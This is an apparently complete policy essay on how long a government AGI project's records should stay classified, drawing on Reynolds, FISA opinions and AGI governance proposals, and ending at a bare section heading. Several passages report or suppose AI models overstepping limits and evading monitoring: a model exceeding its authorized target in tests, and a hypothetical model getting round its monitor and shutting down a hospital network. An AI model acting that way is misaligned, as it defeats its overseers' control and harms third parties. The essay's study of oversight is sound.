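Intelligence about a rival's AI program goes out of date about as fast as the program itself. By 2030, hardly anyone will need to know how many chips a Chinese lab had in March 2027. How an agency obtained that information can stay sensitive for much longer. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to target Chinese lab executives, research leads and computer systems. A 30-year-old researcher who started passing documents to those agencies in 2027 would be 55 when the 25-year rule applied, and could still go to prison.

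The agency could release an estimate of something like a data center's size, without the source, once the same fact was available from satellite images, company filings or the rival's own announcements. This works badly for a remark that only four people heard, because publishing it would show that one of them was the source. Such information might become safe only when the source has died or is out of reach, and sometimes not even then if the source left family behind.

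Estimates of a rival's progress are also likely to be part of the case for starting a state AGI project. A bare statement such as "we believed they were six months behind us" would often let the public check that case without exposing anyone.

### Incidents, legal opinions and approvals

A report on an AI incident is safe to publish in full when the developer has fixed the problem and other models in use don't share it. Companies have been quick to fix problems. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test based on the incident and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. One test can't prove that the problem is gone, but the incident was useful to other developers because it was recent.

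Other models may have the same weakness for years. The project could still promptly disclose that a model had evaded its monitor, how often it did so, and what harm resulted, while leaving out the steps the model took.

A legal opinion on whether the project may train on Americans' tax records, for example, would contain some facts about the project and an argument about the law. Legal reasoning is not a category of information that officials can classify, so the argument should be safe to release from the start, with the secret facts removed. An agency may still claim legal privilege, as the White House did over its draft order on AI security. But privilege doesn't depend on how dangerous the information is, so the pace of AI development is no reason for it to lapse.

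Approval memos mix several of these types of information. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) covers what companies could disclose before a large training run, including the dates, the computing power, the expected capabilities and how long testers will have. Belfield would give the public only enough information about security measures to confirm that they are adequate, and give governments the rest. Belfield also notes that large training sites are becoming hard to hide, since their power supply is often visible by satellite.

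Belfield was writing about companies' voluntary commitments, but the same approach suits the March 2027 memo:

| Part of the memo | What would make it safe to release | Could that happen? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site | Satellite images or local records reveal it | Probably before the run ends |
| The number of chips | Rivals can estimate it, or have larger clusters | Very likely |
| The training method | Rivals have it or something better | Probably, but it is hard to confirm |
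| How the previous model got around the monitoring tool | Nobody relies on a similar tool | Perhaps not for decades |
| The refused two-month delay | Nothing further, if it gives no technical details | It is safe on the day the director signs |

### Could automated research make old methods useful again?

So far, the training method has only become less sensitive with time. Automated AI research could reverse this. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. In a simple forecast from the research organization METR, AI does over 99% of the tasks by 2032. IFP expects companies' weights and research advances to become more valuable to spies, to rivals and to AI agents trying to improve themselves.

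A project's archive might contain thousands of ideas that its staff dropped because they lacked the time or the chips to test them. Automated researchers could test them all, and might not need a full description of each. GLM-5.3 could work out a Firefox flaw from the patch that fixed it, and a much stronger model might work out a training method from a memo with half the text blacked out. Reviewers deciding what to redact would then have to consider what an AI could infer from the remaining text, which is harder than looking for secret words.

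On the other hand, automated researchers would also rediscover old methods faster on their own. A rival with excellent automated researchers would have little need for the project's notes, and a rival with none would struggle to use them. The archive would be most valuable to a rival in between, perhaps a government with plenty of chips and automated researchers that are good at running experiments but poor at choosing them. Such a rival could well exist, at least for a few years.

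If old methods become useful again, it will probably be soon after the automation arrives, which on the forecasts above means the late 2020s or early 2030s. A 2027 method would still be dangerous in December 2052 only if it stayed valuable through roughly 20 years of automated research, which is possible but seems very unlikely. The risk is a good reason to have an expert review a training method again just before its release, but it doesn't justify a 25-year wait.

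## What can a late release still do for accountability?

Most of an AI project's secrets should be safe to publish within a few years, so a 25-year wait protects little after that. Its cost depends on what people could have done with the records in the meantime. There are four main possibilities, each with its own deadline:

| Use of the record | Who would act on it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
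| Stop or change a decision | Congress, agency heads, public critics | The next training or deployment decision |
| Punish or remove those responsible | Voters, the President, Congress, prosecutors | The next election, the end of a term, or the time limit for criminal charges |
| Compensate people whom the decision harmed | Courts, agencies, Congress | The time limit for civil claims |
| Correct the historical record | Historians, journalists, families | None |

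Elections have fixed dates, so even a fairly short delay can push a record's release past one. If an administration makes a decision at a random point between two presidential elections and the record opens six months later, voters will see it before the next election about 88% of the time. With a two-year delay the figure is 50%, and with a delay of four years or more it is zero.

The legal deadlines are similarly short. Prosecutors generally have five years from the offense to bring federal charges. Someone injured by a federal employee's negligence generally has two years to file a claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act. Courts often start those two years only when the injured person could have learned the cause. Secrecy can therefore postpone the deadline for seeking compensation, though it usually doesn't postpone the deadline for bringing charges.

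### The crash report in United States v. Reynolds

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force refused to hand over the report. Its Secretary, Thomas Finletter, swore that the plane had been on a confidential mission and that disclosure would not be in the public interest. The trial judge asked to read the report privately, and the government refused that too. The judge therefore treated negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. In 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision without seeing the report, and its ruling formally established the "state secrets" privilege. The widows then settled for $170,000.

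Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father died in the Waycross crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*. Early in 2000 she learned on the internet that the Air Force had declassified its accident records, and she ordered those on the crash. The cause turned out to be negligence by mechanics, the crew and the base commander, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court Rejects Fraud Claim in 1953 State Secrets Ruling*.

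The families went back to court and asked for more than $1 million, the money they had lost in the settlement plus decades of interest. The Supreme Court declined to hear their case in June 2003. A district court dismissed their next lawsuit in 2004, and an appeals court upheld that dismissal in September 2005.

The main obstacle was the age of the case. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Clement, Keisler and colleagues, pointed out that a party normally has one year to ask a court to reopen a judgment because of the other side's fraud. That year had run out by about 1954, so even the present 25-year rule would have released the report roughly 20 years too late.

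The families had to prove "fraud upon the court" instead, which has no such time limit but requires egregious misconduct. Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, called the presumption against reopening such a case "a steep cliff-face to scale". The court decided that the Air Force's secrecy claim could reasonably be read to cover the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment on board. On that reading, the claim was not a lie, even though the report contained little about the equipment.

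The delay also made the secrecy harder to challenge. Aldisert noted that it was nearly impossible to know which minor details would have interested a Soviet spy 50 years earlier, so judges would owe the government some deference. A judge in 2052 would have the same trouble with the March 2027 memo. By then the number of chips would look trivial, but the government could say it had mattered at the time, and few people could contradict it.

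The government reasonably replied to the claim for money that it had offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members, and that the widows chose to settle when they might have won at trial. The accident report could have strengthened their position in 1953. In 2000 their children found in it an explanation for the crash, but the settlement and the state secrets privilege stayed in place.

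### Payments to the families of radiation subjects

The victims of the government's human radiation experiments did somewhat better. In January 1994, President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate experiments from 1944 to 1974. Its report, published in October 1995, recommended a personal apology and money for subjects, or their next of kin, if officials had withheld information from them to avoid embarrassment or legal liability and so denied them the chance to pursue a grievance.

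The committee therefore treated the secrecy itself as a reason to pay compensation. It concluded that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

The Clinton administration reported that the government had settled claims with the families of 16 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. The families had waited about half a century, and by then prosecuting the people responsible was no longer realistic.

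These payments show that a government can, if it wants to, compensate people long after they could have won in court. The Cold War was over, and Clinton could apologize for the experiments without admitting any fault of his own. Families harmed by a state AGI project might get the same treatment in the 2050s, or the administration then might rely on the time limits, as the government did with the Reynolds families.

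### How soon do surveillance court opinions appear?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and oversees how intelligence agencies collect communications. Some of its opinions decide what the surveillance laws mean, so for years the public could read the laws but not the court's interpretation of them.

In 2010 the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a voluntary process for declassifying important FISA court opinions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move to Declassify FISA Court Rulings Yields No Results* reports that the process had not yet produced any declassified records.

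In 2015 Congress made the review a legal duty. Under the U.S. Code's *Declassification of significant decisions, orders, and opinions*, the Director of National Intelligence must review every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law. The review must now finish within 180 days of its start, but an office that wanted more time could start it late.

In 2025 the system worked fairly well. In July, ODNI (2025), the director's office, published an opinion from January in which the court had refused to approve a surveillance technique. ODNI released two more in August, and ODNI released another in September. The government blacked out parts of all four, but they came out much faster than most classified records:

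| Date of opinion | Date of release | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | July 11, 2025 | About six months |
| February 2025 | August 19, 2025 | About six months |
| March 18, 2025 | September 12, 2025 | 178 days |
| April 2025 | August 19, 2025 | About four months |
| March 17, 2026 | Still secret on November 28, 2026 | At least 256 days |

The two March opinions are the most useful comparison. Both concern Section 702, a law that let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. In doing so, agencies also collected many Americans' messages. The law was due to expire in 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

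According to the Brennan Center, the 2025 opinion revealed that the FBI had evaded search rules from 2024. The opinion came out about nine months before Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, so members of Congress and their critics had plenty of time to use it.

In the 2026 opinion, the judge found serious problems with the filtering tools that agencies use to search the collected data. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the opinion's release by May 15, before the debate on renewal, but the administration didn't comply. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the 180-day deadline passed on September 13 with the opinion still secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for its release on November 24. The opinion was still secret four days later, when EPIC posted PPC Land's *US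 surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*.

Even if the office had met its 180-day deadline in September, the opinion would have come out three months after the law lapsed. It could still have informed the next debate, since the court's approval lets the program run until March 2027 and Congress has been considering whether to restore the law.

A delay of a few weeks can matter too. The Cato Institute (2026), which had sued the FBI for records of Section 702 violations, found that the bureau finished reviewing some of them by March 23, then held them for more than two weeks as a vote on renewing Section 702 approached. Cato was a party to the case, but the review date comes from the FBI's own documents.

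### Does the prospect of exposure restrain officials?

An official who expects the public to read a memo one day might make a better decision before signing it. If this effect is strong, a 25-year rule could improve decisions in 2027 even though the public couldn't read the records until 2052.

The argument depends on officials expecting to be alive when the record opens, on readers being able to identify them, and on their still caring about their reputations. Each is fairly doubtful after 25 years. A 60-year-old director has roughly even odds of reaching 85. Finletter, who signed the Air Force's claim of secrecy in Reynolds, died in 1980, two decades before Loether found the report. An agency might also black out names, or get an exemption that keeps the whole memo closed until 2077.

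Officials who do survive may not worry much about embarrassment so far ahead. Suppose the director cares 10% less about it for each year of delay. Exposure after two years would then carry 81% of the weight of immediate exposure, after five years 59%, and after 25 years only 7%, even if the director were certain to live that long. The 10% is invented, and some people, who might well include a President, care a great deal about how history will judge them, though the average program manager probably doesn't.

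The assumptions look much more plausible if the release comes after two years. Nearly all the officials would be alive, and many would still be in government or looking for a job at an AI company.

The best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which changed its rules on transcripts in 1993. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that releasing them would make meetings "nearly unproductive", because members would stop airing tentative ideas. The committee settled on releasing the transcripts after five years, according to LSE (2017).

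*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses software to compare what members said before and after the change. It looks for two effects that theory predicts: discipline, where members prepare more carefully because outsiders will eventually judge their work, and conformity, where they avoid saying anything that could look foolish or out of line. The study finds both, and its measure of members' influence on the discussion suggests that discipline mattered more.

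This is decent evidence that people respond to exposure five years away. The response would probably be stronger with a two-year delay and weaker with a 25-year one, but the study didn't test either. It also measured how members talked, which is easier to change than what they decide.

Another difference is that the Federal Reserve recorded its meetings anyway, so members couldn't keep an awkward remark out of the transcript. The director of a state AGI project could use a hallway conversation to refuse the delay a safety reviewer wanted, then leave the refusal out of the memo. The reviewer, however, would have good reason to object in writing, because the objection might look wise later.

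Officials can also respond to the fear of exposure with more secrecy, as the Atomic Energy Commission evidently did in its 1947 memo on radiation experiments. Its officials hid the experiments, and there is little sign that the fear made them treat the subjects better.

### The March 2027 memo at four release dates

The paragraph on the refused two-month delay is the most useful part of the memo for accountability. This is what a reader could do with it at different dates:

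| Release date | Change a decision | Punish or remove | Compensate | Correct the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2027 (six months) | Too late for this training run, possibly in time for deployment or the next run | Yes, and 14 months before the presidential election | Yes, if the model has harmed someone | Yes, with technical details removed |
| March 2029 (two years) | Only for later models | The director perhaps, but the election is over | Usually | Yes |
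| March 2032 (five years) | Only as a general lesson | Voters could punish the party, but most criminal charges are nearly out of time | Only if a court starts the clock late | Yes |
| March 2052 (25 years) | No | No | Only if the government chooses to pay | Yes |

Even a release after six months would come too late to affect the decision in the memo, because the delay the reviewer wanted would have ended in May. But the project would soon face the same choice with a newer model, and Congress could ask the director whether anyone had fixed the monitoring tool.

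A release in March 2029 would come after both the presidential election in November 2028 and the end of the President's term in January 2029, even though a two-year delay sounds short for a government record. Releasing the memo five months earlier, before the election, would be far more useful to voters. After a March release, the new administration could still dismiss the director, unless the director had already left for another job.

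Refusing a delay isn't a crime, so prosecutors would probably need a separate offense to charge. Suppose that in June 2027 the director falsely told a congressional committee that no reviewer had objected. Prosecutors would normally have until June 2032 to bring charges for that statement. If the memo came out in March 2032, investigators would have three months to build a case.

The deadline for claiming compensation depends on when the harm happens. If the new model got around its monitoring in January 2028 and shut down a hospital's network, the hospital would normally have until January 2030 to file a claim. Releasing the memo in March 2029 would give its lawyers ten months. If the memo came out in 2032, they would have to argue that the hospital couldn't have discovered the cause sooner.

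The hospital might lose even if it had the memo. The Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims over officials' policy judgments, and the government would surely call the refusal a policy judgment. Earlier release makes compensation possible, but it won't be likely unless Congress changes the law.

By 2052 the memo would mainly interest historians. A release then would still have value, as Loether's search for her father's accident report shows. But an earlier release would be better for historians too, because they could ask the director and the reviewer what happened.

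### Are cleared overseers enough?

Some people would say that the public doesn't need these records quickly, because members of Congress, inspectors general and judges can read secrets while they still matter and act without telling a rival anything. On this view, cleared overseers provide accountability in time, and public release is only for history.

The U.S. Code requires the Attorney General to send congressional committees the surveillance court's significant opinions within 45 days. According to *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office, the Justice Department delivered the March 2026 opinion to Congress in April. The committees therefore had it for at least six weeks before Section 702 lapsed. No plausible declassification rule would have made the full text public that quickly.

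However, the overseers couldn't do much with the opinion in public. In a letter to colleagues on June 3, Wyden (2026), who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote that it described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. To learn what the abuses were, senators and their cleared staff had to read a second, classified letter in a secure office. The law lapsed nine days later, so the classified letter may have changed some votes. Voters can't tell whether it did, or whether their senator read it.

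Wyden had been in a similar position before. The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026) recounts how he publicly pressed the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, in 2013 about the collection of Americans' phone records. The public learned about the program months later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. Some overseers had known about the program for years, but it took public knowledge to change it. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, in the same law that created the duty to review surveillance court opinions.

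Cleared overseers also depend on the executive branch for their information. They got the 2026 opinion because a court wrote it and a statute required the Justice Department to share it. In a state AGI project, no court would have to approve the March 2027 training run, and under present law nobody would have to send the director's memo to Congress within 45 days. A committee could ask for the memo, but only if someone had told its members that a safety reviewer had objected.

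## What do plans for state AGI projects say about releasing records?

Six detailed proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover who should learn what about the most advanced AI, but none sets a date by which a state AGI project must release the records it has withheld. One would have nearly all AI research published almost immediately. The others would mostly require reports to officials and auditors, or require companies to publish information when they release a model.

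Earlier writing was even less specific. The 2024 commission recommendation for a Manhattan Project-like program came with almost no further detail, as Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* complained. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with its final stage in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information. Later writers have described much of how such a project would be organized but have paid far less attention to its records.

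### Reports for leaders and auditors

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for a project under direct US government control, has the most thorough reporting rules. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability from a list drawn up in advance. They would also report each time the project's "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, grew by a set factor.

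The number of reports depends a lot on the factor chosen. OpenAI's safety rules call for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If the project increased its effective compute 64-fold, staff would file six reports using OpenAI's factor and two using Google DeepMind's.

These reports would go to the project's board, chosen officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and a team that estimates risk. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which the government uses to tell the President about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

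Under this plan, the director in the story of the March 2027 memo could not have approved the training run alone. A supermajority of the board would have had to accept a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run was safe enough. The reviewer could also have taken the objection to a three-person panel anonymously, through a representative. So more people would have known about the disagreement, and some of them could have stopped the run.

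The public would have learned much less. Hastings-Woodhouse describes only one regular route to publication, which already exists in law and would apply if the project were a defense contract. Twice a year, the Secretary of Defense must send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general and make them public within 60 days, except for anything whose release could threaten national security. An event at the start of a six-month reporting period could become public about eight months later, plus the time it takes to write the report. That is very fast for classified records. But the public would get the inspector general's findings, not the memo, and only if the inspector general had looked into the refused delay.

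If the project paused because of an imminent catastrophic risk, Hastings-Woodhouse would have the United States tell China and ideally provide verifiable evidence of the capabilities that caused the pause. The plan doesn't require the government to tell the public, so China might learn more than American voters. It would be hard to justify keeping that evidence from Americans for 25 years after showing it to their government's main rival.

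### A treaty that ends before its secrets do

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a plain-English draft treaty for a project with nine founding members, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Its model is Intelsat, an international satellite organization. The treaty would create only an interim arrangement, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

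That limits how long the first version of the institution can last, not how long its records can stay secret. If the project developed AGI in 2029, the members would need a new arrangement by 2034, but they could hand all the files to the successor institution without releasing any. If the March 2027 memo were an American record with the longest ordinary classification, it would stay secret until 2052.

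The renegotiation could help indirectly by giving governments an opportunity to demand publication. But their voters would have to judge the permanent arrangement without knowing what the project had done under the first one.

The draft treaty does not require records to be published, but its voting rules suggest who would decide whether to publish them. Releasing a model's weights is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could block a release but not approve one alone. Other decisions need a simple majority. Publishing an incident report is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could presumably approve or refuse it alone.

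Forethought describes the treaty as unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its specifics, so the publication rule may be missing only because nobody has written one yet.

### Four levels of openness

In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its work on transparency, the group says each project has to choose how long to wait before outsiders learn of an experiment or a training run, and who gets access.

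It compares four regimes:

| Regime | What leaves the research site | Could outsiders check the safety case? | Guess at the share of algorithms that would leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, including code and documentation | Yes, in detail | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports with redactions, and researchers going home | Only as far as the redactions allow | 47% |
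| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, and researchers have to stay on site | No, they would have to trust the auditors inside | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale AI research is banned | There would be no new models to check | None given |

In the first three regimes, model weights also move to separate, guarded data centers that run the models for users. The public can use the models but can't download them. American and Chinese inspectors can see enough to verify that neither country is cheating.

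Under filtered transparency, the American and Chinese governments both have to approve a report before it leaves the site, so China could stop Americans from reading about an American project. Existing rules could give partners in a multinational project a similar veto.

The group prefers total research transparency. The site would keep weights, some training data and other sensitive material in a database that nobody could view directly. Everything else, including code, prompts and models' written reasoning, would go into a second database, and anyone could request material from it. Whatever left the site would also go into a free public archive. The site could send out only about one megabyte per second, to make it harder to smuggle out weights. People would bid for that capacity.

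At that speed, transferring out a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days, even if the transfer used the whole connection. A three-page memo would take a fraction of a second, so the limit would barely delay ordinary documents, though it could create a long queue for training logs.

But even this regime might not make the March 2027 memo public. Outsiders could look up the tests in which the previous model got around its monitoring tool, and they would see the new training run begin. However, the director's refusal of the two-month delay is a management decision, and the record of it could be in an office file outside the research databases. The proposal is much clearer about publishing research than about publishing officials' decisions on what to do with it.

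### Why publish almost immediately?

The group mainly argues that secrecy would limit governments' access to independent expertise when they have to decide, for example, whether a new type of model is too dangerous to build. Most of the people who understood the research would work for the developer that the government was trying to regulate. Publication would let academics, competitors and anyone else with the skill look for mistakes before the government decides.

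It would also weaken one reason to race, because a developer would gain little from a risky new method if competitors could copy it immediately. A company or government would find it harder to train a hidden loyalty into a model if outsiders could follow each step of the training.

There is some practical evidence that even short delays are harmful. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an employee of METR describes preparing a public report on whether AI companies could lose control of their models. The companies could redact what they had shared, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. Once they could talk to a wider range of peers, a whole set of new considerations came up. This is one person's account of one project, but it suggests that a six-month delay, which is very short for classified information, could let a safety argument go unchallenged for most of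 a model's useful life.

The same author doubts that total research transparency is likely, because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project also expects the leading companies and much of the executive branch to oppose it.

The group admits two other drawbacks. Covert projects would obtain algorithms, and developers might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results. The second drawback is more serious than the guarded remarks at the Federal Reserve, because a skipped test could leave a dangerous flaw undiscovered.

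### What the leak estimates mean

The figures of 67%, 47% and 14% are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts, and they aren't based on a count of past leaks. The first figure is below 100% mainly because some progress comes from large training datasets, which would stay on site even if the project published everything else.

If the guesses are about right, redacting reports while letting researchers go home would protect only another 20% of the algorithms, because researchers can remember what they have seen. To protect many more, the project would have to keep researchers on site and cut off their communications. Even then, about one algorithm in seven would leak.

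The estimates don't include how long the leaks would take. Someone choosing a declassification date would need to know whether to expect an idea to reach a rival after ten days or ten years. The group has said it would welcome forecasts from security experts that include this timing.

How much the leaks matter depends on what covert projects could do with them. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about such projects and describes different intuitions within the team. The group recommends publication because it worries more about badly informed regulation than about covert projects. Someone more worried about covert projects could accept all three estimates and still choose algorithmic security.

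### Publishing safety evidence without the methods

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had earlier made a less radical proposal. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that AI companies typically tell the public about a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer before telling the public, leaving a few dozen people to work out whether the system is safe.

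Kokotajlo wants rules that would make this impossible. Once a developer's models reached certain scores, it would have to publish its best internal results. It would also have to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models it was still using only internally, and keep a public safety case up to date. Employees could criticize the safety case on social media without asking permission, which would have let the reviewer in March 2027 post an objection the same day.

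Kokotajlo concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks officials will exaggerate the harm, since China will find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is a good argument for publishing capability scores and safety cases, because a competent spy agency could discover most of what they contain by other means. It is less convincing for training methods, but his proposal doesn't require developers to publish those.

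### What companies would have to publish

Two documents from June 2, 2026 would create publication duties for private developers. The duties could also reach a state AGI project's contractors.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that companies publish their safety frameworks and reports on how they evaluate severe risks. CAISI, the government's testing center, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. Developers would have to disclose the findings and their responses, but the blueprint sets no deadline for doing so. Developers would also send CAISI measurements of how much AI is speeding up their own AI research. These might be the most important early warning, but OpenAI doesn't propose a date for making them public.

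The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The report would have to include the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

A state AGI project could avoid most of these requirements. The draft defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that only used its model itself would not have to publish a report. A contractor that gave its model to the government to use might have to publish one, but it could leave out risks from the government's own plans, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

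The rule on redactions is the closest thing in these plans to a timetable. Developers could black out trade secrets or information that would endanger national security, but they would have to explain the redactions and keep the missing text for at least five years. They wouldn't have to publish it after that, and could presumably delete it. The section would also lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, so the duty to keep the text could end before the five years were up.

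Independent auditors would send CAISI much more detailed reports twice a year. The draft exempts these reports from FOIA with no end date. An audit of a private model could therefore stay unreleased longer than the director's Top Secret memo, which would have a declassification date.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who learns | What they learn | When | Who may withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
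| Hastings-Woodhouse | Board, chosen officials, auditors and risk monitors | Capabilities and risks | Every quarter, at compute thresholds, or urgently | The Defense Department can remove security information from public audit findings |
| Forethought | Outsiders, if members vote to release something | Possibly model weights | No date | The United States can block the release of weights |
| AI Futures Project (preferred regime) | Everyone | Nearly all research | Almost immediately | Weights, some data and a little other information stay closed |
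| *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* | The public and at least 10,000 researchers | Scores and safety case, with model access for the researchers | While the developer is still using the model internally | Developers keep the weights |
| OpenAI | The public and CAISI | Safety frameworks and test findings | No publication deadline | Companies, for security or commercial reasons |
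| US House of Representatives draft | The public, CAISI and some state attorneys general | Risk assessments, with audits only for officials | By deployment for the public report | Developers, if they explain the redactions |

The faster plans all provide for publishing current information about models, but none has a procedure for later reviewing whether a redacted paragraph still needs to be secret.

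### The security case for keeping records closed

A security official could make a strong argument against this openness because the most valuable secrets are so small. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation based partly on interviews with researchers at leading AI companies, reports that some individual insights could let a rival train models ten times more efficiently. One expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. A reviewer might release a harmless-looking paragraph that contained one, and nobody could take it back.

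*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), warns that stolen insights could save an adversary years of work and might make dangerous capabilities easier to build. It identifies 44 ways an adversary could obtain them, many of which don't involve hacking. The information is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. On this view, a project that already has trouble closing these routes shouldn't add another by publishing its files.

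*America's Superintelligence Project* assumes that the Chinese government already knows every algorithmic secret that American AI companies have today, but calls this a bad reason to keep leaking new ones. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could grow into an overwhelming advantage. A government that publishes records too early might therefore lose the contest that the project was meant to win, but it can still publish records that it has withheld for too long.

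This is a good case for protecting methods while they are new, but it doesn't justify anything close to 25 years of secrecy. RAND's figures help show why. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret that makes training ten times more efficient is worth about 27 months of ordinary progress. An archive of secrets that together made it 1,000 times more efficient would be worth less than seven years. To be worth 25 years, the archive would have to make training nearly 200 billion times more efficient.

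The calculation is crude because it assumes that rivals keep finding improvements at the historical rate. A rival that never found a particular idea might stay behind for longer. But the error would have to be enormous to justify the 25-year rule for most training methods. Even *America's Superintelligence Project* says the government should quickly declassify intelligence that would help AI companies defend themselves against spies.

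Long secrecy would make more sense if governments slowed AI development. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, and the shutdown regime resembles an existing proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning large training runs and restricting research on better algorithms, potentially for decades, until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. If hardly anyone could lawfully improve on a 2027 training method, that method might still be useful to a covert project in 2052. Even so, that would not justify withholding the paragraph about the refused delay.

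## What would shorter time limits on AI secrets look like?

A shorter limit could end secrecy on a fixed date, when officials decline to renew a short term, after a specified event, when public models match the secret ones, or after a period set separately for each kind of record. Governments and companies have tried or proposed versions of all five. No single one would suit every file of a state AGI project, because some files would be harmless from the first day and others might never be. A mix would probably work best, with a separate period for each kind of record and, for most limits tied to an event, a fixed date in case the event never happens.

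### A date that ends secrecy without review

The simplest design is a maximum age for classified records. Aftergood (2021), in *A “Drop Dead” Date for Classified Info*, proposes a date after which a record's classified status would lapse without any agency having to review the record or formally declassify it.

Steven Garfinkel, who ran the Oversight Office under President Clinton, wanted to set that date at 40 years. Reviewers were releasing far more than 99% of records that old, so reading them first achieved almost nothing. The first draft of Clinton's 1995 order included Garfinkel's date.

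Advocates of openness, including Aftergood, objected that 40 years was too long. They got 25 years, but with nine exemptions, and agencies then had to search the records for exempt information. The shorter limit therefore created much of the review work that Garfinkel had hoped to avoid. The same could happen if a President cut the limit for AI secrets to five years, because agencies would ask for exemptions, and broad ones would create another backlog of records to review.

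Even Aftergood's version has exceptions. A President can't declassify nuclear weapons information by decree, and some treaties require secrecy regardless of a record's age. Aftergood would also allow a rare exception for an old document that still posed a specific threat.

In May 2023 nine senators from both parties introduced a bill, S. 1541, that would have put time limits into law. It did not pass. The U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform Act of 2023* (2023) set these limits:

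| Situation | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary classified information | 25 years, or an earlier date or event that the official chooses |
| The agency head sees no likely way to declassify it by then | 50 years, if the Oversight Office's director or the President agrees |
| Records of permanent historical value | December 31 of the 50th year, "whether or not the records have been reviewed" |
| The President postpones any of these dates | Up to 10 more years, renewable, with written notice to Congress within 30 days |
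| An agency head postpones the 50-year release to protect a human source or weapons of mass destruction information | The same |

These limits would have made little difference to AI secrets. The March 2027 memo could have stayed secret until March 2052, about nine months earlier than under the present 25-year rule, and the President could have renewed a postponement repeatedly.

Other parts of the bill would have done more. Officials could have classified information only if the expected harm from disclosure outweighed the public interest in it, including the interest in accountability. Each part of an agency would also have paid into a declassification fund in proportion to the number of classified records it produced, so overclassifying would have cost it money.

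The main problem with a single date is that it suits typical records, while the serious danger comes from a few unusual ones. If a state AGI project has a million records and 99% of them are harmless after five years, a five-year date would also release the 10,000 that aren't. One of those might confirm that a particular change to a virus works. The project could avoid much of this danger by keeping such findings in separate files that the date doesn't apply to. Doing this from the start would save it from having to read every record five years later to find them.

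### A short term that officials have to renew

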